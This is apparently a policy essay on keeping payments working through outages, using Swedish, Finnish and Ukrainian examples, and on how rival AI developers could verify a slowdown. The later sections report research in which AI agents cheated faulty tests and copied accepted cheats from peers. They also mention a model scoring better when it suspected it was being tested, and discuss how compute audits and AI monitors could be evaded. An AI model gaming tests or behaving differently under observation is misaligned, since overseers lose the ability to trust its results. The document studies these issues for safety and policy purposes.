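Cash also depends on shops taking it and companies delivering it. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* found that 85% of Swedish companies selling essential goods accepted cash, but the network that transports and sorts it has shrunk as people use less cash. Traders can't get change from cash machines, for instance. The Riksbank asks people to pay in cash now and then so that the network survives.

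Ukraine has gone further and prepared bank branches to work through long power cuts. Its central bank told every bank to contribute 35% of its branches to the POWER BANKING network. According to the Association of Ukrainian Banks' *The map of POWER BANKING network branches is now in Action*, the network has about 2,400 branches, almost 55% of those operating outside occupied areas. These branches have their own power, backup communications, extra staff and better arrangements for transporting cash. This is expensive, but it has been tested under attack. After Russian strikes cut electricity in Kyiv and several regions, UNN's *Banking system works stably after enemy attack* reported that card terminals, cash machines and banking apps were working, with problems at only one large bank.

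### How a card payment works offline

A shop's terminal normally sends each card payment to the customer's bank for approval, but during an outage the chip in the card can approve it instead. In 2025, Sweden's banks, shops and card networks agreed with the Riksbank to make this possible for purchases of food, medicine and fuel during outages of up to seven days. The scheme has been in force since 1 July 2026.

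Suppose a customer called Karin buys food for SEK 600, and her bank has programmed her card to approve up to SEK 1,500 offline.

1. The terminal tries to reach Karin's bank and gets no answer.
2. Karin inserts her card and enters her PIN. The terminal checks that the card is genuine and the PIN is correct.
3. The terminal checks that the purchase is below the shop's limit for a single offline payment, which the card networks agreed to set at SEK 2,000 or more.
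4. The chip adds SEK 600 to Karin's earlier offline purchases. If the total is no more than SEK 1,500, it approves the payment, and the terminal stores it.
5. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment to the shop's payment company, which pays the shop. Karin's bank takes SEK 600 from her account and pays the payment company.

If Karin has only SEK 200 in her account, her bank still has to pay the full SEK 600. She then owes the bank SEK 400, and the bank loses that sum if she never repays it.

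The chip can't check Karin's balance, so the bank uses the SEK 1,500 limit to cap its loss. She could make two purchases of SEK 600, but the chip would decline a third because the total would exceed the limit. If a bank has a million such cards and 2% of the holders have empty accounts, spend the full SEK 1,500 and never repay it, the bank loses SEK 30 million. Without a limit, those 20,000 people could keep spending for as long as the outage lasted.

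The limit also has to be high enough to be useful. Under the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), new cards should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. The count returns to zero when the customer next makes an ordinary online payment. Banks have to choose the limit in advance, because they can't change it while the card is cut off from their systems.

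Some people can't use the scheme. Banks don't give offline cards to customers they wouldn't grant an overdraft, or to most people under 18. Others may have forgotten their PIN or carry only a phone. In Finland, up to 78% of payments at terminals are contactless, according to Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025).

A shop can accept contactless payments during an outage if it has agreed to use delayed authorisation. The terminal stores the payment, and the customer's bank decides whether to approve it after the connection returns. By then the customer has eaten the food, so the shop bears the loss if the bank refuses. Finance Finland describes how liability is typically divided:

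| How the customer pays offline | Who loses if the account is empty |
|---|---|
| Card and PIN, approved by the chip | The bank that issued the card |
| Card and PIN, beyond what the chip allows | The shop |
| Contactless card | The shop |
| Phone | The shop |

A shop may still gain by taking the risk. If it pays €80 for goods that it sells for €100, it profits as long as banks refuse less than a fifth of the payments by value. It can tolerate more refusals for food that would otherwise spoil. It can also limit the size of each purchase or sell only certain goods.

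Finance Finland roughly estimates that cards could keep working offline for about a week. Offline payments still need electricity at the till, so they would have done little for small Spanish shops without generators when the power failed. The terminal also uses cryptography to check that a card is real. If an AI-assisted attack broke that cryptography, forgers could make cards that passed the check, and offline payments would be unsafe to rely on until banks replaced the real cards.

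### Settling the payments afterwards

Shops need to know before an outage which payments they will be able to collect. In Sweden before the new agreement, the bank usually bore the loss on an offline Mastercard payment and the shop bore it on a Visa payment. Cautious shopkeepers therefore had a reason to refuse Visa cards during an outage, even though the customers using them might be just as reliable. Only 29% of companies selling essential goods told the Riksbank that they could take cards offline.

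In Norway, by contrast, selected food, fuel and pharmacy retailers have since 2022 had a guarantee covering up to seven days of offline purchases, and the banks that issue the cards share the losses. Sharing the losses protects a bank whose customers live where the damage is worst, but it also gives each bank less reason to be careful about who gets a card, because the others pay part of its losses.

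Under delayed authorisation, the bank must decide which shops to pay when a customer has overspent. Suppose a customer has €100 in the bank and three shops each hold a stored payment of €60 from that customer. If the bank approves payments as they arrive, the first shop to reconnect receives €60 and the others get nothing. Shops in the worst-damaged area would reconnect last and lose most. Paying the earliest purchase first would be fairer to them but would still leave two shops unpaid. Dividing the money equally would give each shop €33.33, but the bank would have to wait until every shop had reported.

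A long outage would also leave shops short of money for restocking. A grocer might hold €50,000 in valid payments that he can't yet use to pay anyone, while his wholesaler wants to be paid on Friday. A rule could suspend penalties for late payment, or a central bank could let banks lend the grocer part of what he holds, perhaps 80%. Traders could also report what they owe each other and cancel matching debts, which would have reduced the number of unsettled cheques in Ireland. Finance Finland leaves open how to support shops and banks financially if a disruption drags on. It would be better for governments to decide this in advance, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours them.

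Countries also disagree about whether to make offline payments compulsory. Estonia and Latvia have passed laws, while Sweden relied on an agreement. Finance Finland, which represents the financial industry, prefers voluntary measures, arguing that national laws can't bind foreign companies and are slow to change. An industry group is likely to oppose new obligations, but its point about foreign companies is fair, since even Estonia's law follows the rules of the international card networks.

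### Backup accounts

Offline cards would not help for long if a bank lost access to its own records. *Finland's experiences with sector-wide backup solutions* (Välimäki, 2023) describes the system of emergency accounts that Finland has prepared for this. Välimäki was on the board of the Bank of Finland, which had worried that much of the country's banking and card processing depended on computers abroad and cables under the Baltic.

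Finnish banks regularly send information on customers' accounts and debit cards to the Financial Stability Authority. If a cyberattack disabled a solvent bank for a long time, the government could activate a backup system, and the authority would let the bank's customers make and receive domestic transfers, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from certain machines. Their accounts would move back once the bank recovered. The Bank of Finland runs a separate backup for payments between banks and can activate it without waiting for the government.

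Finland chose this authority partly because banks were already sending it account data for deposit insurance, so it needed fewer new connections. Parliament received the bill in late June 2022, and the law took effect on 11 July. The authorities had argued for such preparations for years without success. Opponents preferred protecting the cables to making banks pay for duplicate systems, and they thought each bank should be responsible only for its own continuity. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended most of this resistance.

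The second objection does not account for how a failure spreads. If one bank goes offline, customers of other banks may rush to withdraw cash, so the failure harms others more than it harms the bank itself. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on backups.

The accounts would be only as accurate as the latest report. If a bank reported on Monday night and failed on Wednesday, the authority would not know about a salary that arrived on Tuesday. It could let everyone spend a small amount at first and correct the balances later, but it would then face the same risk of loss as a bank that issues offline cards.

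### Copies that an attacker can't change

Several Ukrainian banks moved their data to cloud services so that missiles could not destroy it. This may not protect the records from someone who alters them. If an attacker changes a balance and the bank's backup updates every second, the backup will be wrong a second later. The bank also needs older copies that nobody can overwrite, preferably on a separate system with different administrators. Keeping these copies longer costs more in storage but improves the bank's chance of finding one from before the attack.

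Property registers need the same protection, plus a way to prove when an entry was made. A registry can do this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if even one letter of the file changes. Suppose the registry calculates a hash of all its titles every night and sends it to a court, a university and a newspaper. If someone later produces a deed supposedly registered in March, the registry can recalculate the hash of its March copy with and without that deed, and only the true version will match the published code. Even a forger who had broken the registry's digital signature couldn't backdate the deed to March. This method is cheap, but it can't show whether the registry recorded the right owner.

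Customers can also lose access because they can't prove who they are. A cyberattack on the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023 stopped some people from logging in to their banking apps, as Dadashova recounts in *Tail risks for payment systems*. The attack also disrupted terminals and cash machines that used Kyivstar's network, but bank branches stayed in touch with head offices through backup connections. Swedish authorities advise people to have more than one way to identify themselves electronically, such as an app and a security device from their bank. A branch where staff can check a passport in person would be a useful last resort, especially once AI can imitate a customer's voice and face.

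Replacing weak cryptography should start with the systems that approve payments and sign new records, because a forgery there does damage immediately. Old documents that must remain valid for decades need a dated hash before anyone can forge the signatures on them. Payment cards take longer to change than software. Sweden's banks plan to update or replace older cards to raise their offline payment limits, and a change of cryptography could require similar work.

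### Paying people whose wages stop

People who lose their wages need money before their savings run out, which may happen within days. To pay them quickly, a government needs a list of people, an account or phone number for each, and a rule for when payments begin. It can prepare all three in advance, whereas investigating each applicant during the crisis would take weeks.

Paying everybody would avoid the delay of finding out who has lost their wages. Suppose a country has ten million adults, a million of whom suddenly lose their wages, and identifying them takes eight weeks. Paying every adult €100 a week for those eight weeks would cost €8 billion, of which €7.2 billion would go to people who still had wages. If the government borrowed that €7.2 billion at 3% and recovered all of it through taxes a year later, the extra cost would be €216 million in interest, a little over a quarter of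 the €800 million that reaches those who need it. The case for paying everybody is weaker if the government can't recover the money or the payments push up food prices.

Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *Can digital cash transfers serve those in active conflict zones?*, found that organisations could deliver digital cash transfers during Sudan's war, and that the money protected vulnerable households from worsening food insecurity. The effects varied with the household and its circumstances, but the money helped most in the least secure areas, even though markets and phone networks are least reliable where there is fighting. Perhaps households there had so few other ways to get food that even an imperfect payment made a large difference.

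The result suggests that governments may not have to wait for order to return before helping people. But a digital transfer buys less when recipients must pay a commission to turn it into cash, as people in Darfur did. Transfers also need funding, and Abay and colleagues report that donors met only a third of the world's humanitarian funding requirements in 2025.

A government facing automation would usually have better records and networks than an aid agency in Sudan. It is more likely to struggle with how long the payments must last. A flood victim may be back at work in a month, while a translator whose occupation has disappeared may never find comparable work. Emergency payments would give her time, but she would then need a permanent source of income. Raising the payments when food prices rise would at least stop inflation from eroding them in the meantime.

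### What the resilience frameworks measure

Research on societal resilience to AI has mostly been about other dangers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) provided a starting point. It argues that controlling what AI systems can do will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more people can deploy powerful systems without safeguards, so society must also reduce the harm these systems cause. The paper traces the steps that lead from an AI system to a harm and looks for ways to avoid, defend against or remedy that harm.

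For an attack on a bank, avoidance might mean keeping the most capable hacking models from criminals. Defence would mean fixing software flaws, and remedy would mean providing emergency accounts. The framework can cover payments. It helps people think of interventions but doesn't measure whether a country has them.

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a country can withstand and respond to harm. The framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make a country easier to harm, coping capacity covers the immediate response, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include how much the country relies on digital services (vulnerability), how quickly organisations install security updates (coping capacity), and how many specialists it is training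 (adaptive capacity). The paper also works through an example on chemical and biological attacks.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia without giving the country a score. The exercise pointed to gaps in cybersecurity staffing and medical stockpiles, among other things. They couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard and no comparable results from other countries. Up-to-date data were often hard to find, and there is still little evidence linking particular indicators to less harm.

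SCAF barely covers exchange. Some of its general indicators, such as tax revenue, control of territory and the impartiality of public services, provide some evidence of whether a state could enforce contracts or pay benefits. None of its proposed indicators measures trade credit or whether shops could take payment offline, and SCAF leaves AI failures in financial markets to future work. Two countries with equally good cybersecurity could get the same result even if people in only one of them could buy food during an outage.

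*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The adapted version has 16 indicators, including how widely a company deploys its agents, how much they can do without approval, whether somebody can stop them quickly, and whether the company repairs or compensates for their mistakes. To test it, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

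Microsoft's documents gave the most detail on measures that also help it sell products, such as verifying an agent's identity and testing its abilities. They gave less on commitments that could cost the company money, including compensation, emergency shutdowns and disclosure of incidents. The study covers only what Microsoft publishes, so it can't show what the company does in private or whether its published safeguards work.

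Two of the framework's indicators bear directly on trade. If an agent orders €10,000 of the wrong parts, the supplier needs to know whose agent it was, and somebody has to pay for the mistake. The framework covers both issues, but not whether the supplier could enforce a claim if the company refused to pay, or whether customers could go on buying and selling if the agents stopped working.

The frameworks could cover exchange with a few fairly simple measures. A government could count the shops that can sell food for a week without a network and the households that have some cash in small notes. It could also measure how long it takes to restore a bank's accounts, pay an emergency benefit or get a small commercial claim through court. Running a drill would give better evidence than asking officials whether they are ready.

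### The case against preparing for collapse

The Iberian blackout did little lasting economic damage. CaixaBank put the loss at nearly €400 million, less than 0.1% of Spain's GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). Faella and Zamora-Pérez cite estimates of up to €1.6 billion. People postponed many purchases and made some of them later that week.

If a blackout like this happened once every ten years and generators for cash machines prevented a quarter of the loss, which is a generous assumption, the generators would be worth €10 million to €40 million a year. With roughly 40,000 machines, that leaves €250 to €1,000 a year per machine for equipment, fuel and guards. Cremades and colleagues report that people in the industry consider such generators expensive and risky in a crisis. They suggest equipping only machines in critical places and encouraging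 people to keep some cash.

Preparation can also do harm. A warning to hold cash could cause the rush it is meant to prevent, particularly if people already doubt their banks. During Greece's debt crisis, people withdrew an estimated €11.2 billion more over about six months than they otherwise would have. Advice given in calm times to hold a fixed, modest sum is much less likely to cause panic. Simons and colleagues also object that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies creating a risk to the people who have to live with it.

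The broadest objection is that milder disruptions are far more likely. An AI transition may bring a few payment outages, a recession and gradual job losses in some occupations, with courts and currencies intact. Money spent preparing for the end of the banking system would then be unavailable for retraining or unemployment benefits.

How much to spend preparing for a disruption depends on its severity as well as its likelihood. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a disruption that costs 0.1% of GDP, and a 0.1% chance of a collapse that costs 50%. The expected annual losses are 0.02% of GDP from the disruption and 0.05% from the collapse, so the collapse matters more although it is 200 times less likely. If the probability of collapse is only 0.01%, its expected loss falls to 0.005%, and the milder disruption matters more. Nobody knows the probability of collapse well enough to choose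 between 0.1% and 0.01%.

Even if collapse is the larger risk, a measure is worth funding only if it would work in a collapse. Offline cards depend on banks eventually paying, and Finland's emergency accounts depend on a functioning government. Neither would have helped much in Somalia in 1991. Few measures would help in such a collapse, apart from keeping some food and useful goods and knowing people who would extend credit.

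These limits favour measures that are worth paying for even if the only disruptions are ordinary ones. Offline cards also help when a storm cuts a cable, and a reliable list for emergency payments is useful in any recession. Sweden can justify both its card scheme and keeping SEK 1,000 at home without predicting anything about AI. A complete parallel banking system for a disaster that may never come is much harder to justify, and it would probably fail if nobody used it between crises.

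## Whether rivals can coordinate during rapid AI progress without an enforcer

Emergency accounts, new cryptography and benefit systems all take years to build, so slower AI progress would make most preparations easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to rivals, and no court could make an American developer and a Chinese one keep a promise to each other. Like the Maghribi traders and their agents, they would need to have more to lose than to gain by cheating.

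### The honesty condition applied to a slowdown

Suppose two developers agree not to train models above a certain level of ability. As in the case of the wholesaler and the shopkeeper, each does best to keep the agreement when

g ≤ p × d × v / (1 − d).

Here v is what a developer gains from each year in which both keep to the limit, through fewer accidents and less money spent on racing. The one-off gain from secretly exceeding the limit is g, the chance that the other developer finds out and starts racing again is p, and the weight a developer puts on the next year is d. The numbers in this table are invented, and v is always 10.

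| Pace of AI progress | Gain from cheating (g) | Weight on next year (d) | Value of future years | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 | 0.9 | 90 | 33% |
| Faster | 40 | 0.85 | 57 | 71% |
| Very fast | 60 | 0.7 | 23 | Even 100% is too low |

Fast progress can raise g because a head start is worth more when today's model helps build the next one. It can lower d because each developer thinks one of them may soon be too far ahead for the agreement to matter. Olson's bandit loots a village for the same reason when he expects a rival to drive him out. Better inspection could save the agreement in the second row but not in the third.

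Fast progress can also make an agreement more valuable. If both developers think a race could end in catastrophe, they might value a year of restraint at 40 instead of 10. Future years in the third row would then be worth 93, and a 64% chance of discovery would be enough. The agreement's value therefore depends heavily on whether both sides believe in the danger. If one side suspects that the other's warnings are a trick to slow it down, its v will be much lower.

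Frequent inspection also helps. If the gain of 60 builds up evenly over a year, a side that cheats under monthly inspections gains only 5 before the other can respond. Using the third row's figures, future months of the agreement are worth about 28, so an 18% chance of discovery at each inspection would be enough to deter cheating. Frequent inspection wouldn't help if the whole gain came from a single breakthrough.

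Progress seems to have sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, recently published a version of this measure for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Improvement on a broad index of abilities has not sped up as much, so it is hard to tell which row of the table is closest to reality.

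### Counting computing power

Inspectors can find advanced computer chips more easily than new training methods, because the chips are expensive, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, while a method can be sent by email. This is why many proposals limit or monitor compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for the strictest safety duties. A modern AI chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would take about 32,000 chips three months.

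On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these had been among the most capable models in the world. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective each year. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 32,000 chips to train would need about 11,000 a year later and 3,600 the year after that. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centres, and more countries and companies could afford one.

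*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every data centre large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

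A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a claim about "most" models allows for the strongest ones to have used more computation. He guesses that training one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. These figures are guesses from an informal discussion, but his reasoning is sound. An agreement needs to detect only dangerous models, and it fails only when training them takes so little computation that it can be done in secret.

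Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A limit on a single training run does not cover those uses. A limit on everything a developer does with its chips would be harder to avoid, but inspectors would need to know much more about the developer's work.

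### Measuring the models instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss as a shared measure. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

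First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

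Developers could also make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Hiding the model's general ability is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its test results, and an auditor might catch the lie.

Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on weaker models, which he thinks is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In automated tests of four Claude models, the average misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which may be why it scored better.

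He proposes combining loss with both tests of finished models and measures of how much AI research AI is doing. This would be harder to cheat than a single number, but it would give rivals more to argue about, because a developer that passes two tests and fails a third will say the third is the least reliable.

### Auditing how companies use their chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, including each job's purpose, model and chip-hours, and then publish the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown lowers this share from 66% to 20%, and most of the chips serve customers instead.

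They accept that simple logs would not be reliable enough, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to falsify them. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further checks, even against determined cheating. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20% might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admits. That could be tolerable if everyone's error is about the same size. But auditing a company's logs can't reveal undeclared chips, which would be the main worry in an agreement between governments.

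The parties must also agree on what counts as capabilities research. Suppose a company trains a model to find mistakes in other models' code. It could call this safety work, but the same model would help its researchers write better code. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and services to customers, but would rather restrict a harmless activity by mistake than exempt one that speeds up AI progress.

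A vague rule can also destroy an agreement that everyone is keeping. If an honest company has a 10% chance each year of looking like a cheat, it has a 41% chance of looking like one at least once in five years. Rivals who resumed racing after the first suspicious report would probably end the agreement over a mistake. They would do better to start with a further inspection or a short suspension.

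Companies don't want to show competitors the evidence that would prove they are complying. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a high level of access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers progress faster.

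A rival therefore has to trust METR's judgement, much as merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model trust the judge who keeps the list of defaulters. This could work if the auditor's reputation is worth more to it than any favour a company could offer. It would be harder between the United States and China, since each would suspect an auditor from the other country.

Companies have nevertheless begun to reveal more. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who acknowledged that his figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. OpenAI and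 Anthropic have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without a matching promise from its rivals. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. These decisions show that a company under heavy competition can stop for a while. They are weaker evidence that rivals could keep an agreement, because a company may pause for its own sake, for example after an accident, and can resume whenever it likes.

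Anthropic could also delay briefly without falling behind. Its best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's own index in November, while OpenAI's best released model scored 176.4, according to 凤凰网. The comparison isn't exact, since the companies' models ran under different conditions and OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model. A pause by a company that was falling behind would be better evidence of whether companies can show restraint while competing.

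Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and America's lead. A company in second place, or the Chinese government, could reasonably read this as an offer to keep a rival ahead. Even so, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably to his proposal.

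Congress could act as an enforcer for American companies by passing a law that binds them all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes speed limits on AI self-improvement, though he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. So far there is only a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

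The United States and China have even less in place. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build. The channel could still be useful, because a government that can explain an accident quickly is less likely to be falsely accused of causing it on purpose.

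The two countries also have rival export controls on AI technology. These require no trust because each government can enforce them on its own exporters. They show that states can restrain their own companies when they want to, which an agreement between states would also require. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls while it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety.

Export controls make it more expensive for China to race, but they also reduce what it would gain from an agreement that left them in place. An American offer to relax them could make compliance more attractive. In the very fast case in the table, if an agreement also gave China access to chips worth 20 a year, China's v would rise from 10 to 30, and an 86% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it from cheating. However, China could use the chips to catch up with the United States and then leave the agreement.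 Renting out computing power would be safer than selling chips, because the owner can cut off a customer who cheats.

Governments also decided at the UN in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. A state gives up nothing by helping to write a draft, so this is a much weaker sign of cooperation than accepting inspectors would be. Compliance would be hard to verify, since a software update can turn a remote-controlled drone into one that chooses its own targets.

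### Trade among AI agents

AI agents that trade for their owners are even harder to hold accountable through reputation than people with forged identities, because an owner can copy an agent a thousand times and give each copy a new name.

A deposit could replace reputation. Suppose an agent could gain $60 by cheating on a contract and has an 80% chance of getting caught. If it would lose a $75 deposit when caught, its expected loss is also $60, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. But if 1,000 copies of the agent share one deposit, they could all cheat at once and gain $60,000. Each open contract therefore needs its own deposit, which would tie up a lot of money.

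The law could instead make owners liable for everything their agents do. Owners would then risk their property and reputation on the conduct of every copy, much as relatives in a Somali diya group pay for a member's offence. This requires a register that connects each agent to a person or company, and a court that can enforce its rulings against them.

A buyer who has dealt with one AI agent may not learn much about the thousands of others running on the same model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents running on the same model behaved very differently depending on what they had seen other agents do. Copying may therefore make reputation less useful than it could in principle, if experience with one agent were a good guide to the rest.

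Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Four-fifths of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, under instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

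Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating.

Catching a cheat often failed to stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent then saw the cheat, which still contained a working method for passing the test. Although the cheat was nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated anyway.

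Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In another experiment, warnings worked much less well if the system had labelled the cheat "accepted". After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat had this label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

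The results depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival did. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

These agents were writing code, not trading, and had no customers to lose, so the experiments don't test whether the threat of exclusion would keep them honest. They do suggest that a public list of offenders should leave out how the offence worked. A marketplace would also be wise to check goods before it marks a sale as complete, because other agents may take the mark on a bad sale as permission to cheat.

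### Few rivals and a possible last round

AI could make agreements easier to monitor. Vaid's reviewer model missed almost nothing, and a similar model could read a data centre's logs every hour, whereas human auditors can check only a sample. But a company hiding a training run would try harder to avoid detection than Vaid's agents did, so a model monitoring it would probably miss more.

An AI auditor might also ease the problem of secrecy. It could read both companies' private records, report only whether each had kept to the limit, and then be deleted along with everything it had learned. But both companies would have to trust the model, and the most capable auditors would come from the same few companies that need auditing.

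AI could also make bargaining and arbitration cheaper. A supplier with a $5,000 claim won't spend $10,000 on lawyers, but might pay $50 for AI arbitration. More victims would then complain, and cheats would be more likely to face judgment. But like the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, the AI arbitrator would depend on other traders to shun anyone who ignored its rulings.

The small number of leading developers also helps. If each has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, independently of the others, there is a 74% chance that all six signatories of the White House accord would keep it. With thirty developers, the chance would be only 21%. A few large companies can also watch each other closely and meet often, which strangers at a medieval fair could not. This advantage will shrink if cheaper training lets more developers reach the frontier.

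Rivals in most markets expect to meet again, but a developer that gains a decisive lead in AI might never need its rivals' cooperation. In the slow case in the table, with a 50% chance of discovery, a developer that cheats expects to lose 45 and gain 30, so the agreement holds. If cheating also has a 40% chance of producing a decisive lead before anyone can respond, the expected loss falls to 27 and the agreement breaks down. Nobody knows how likely such a lead is, but each side will act on its own guess. A developer that thinks its rival is close to a decisive lead has reason to break the agreement first, even if it would prefer to keep it. Inspections frequent enough to show that nobody is close would remove much of that reason, and they would be easier to arrange before either side suspects the other.
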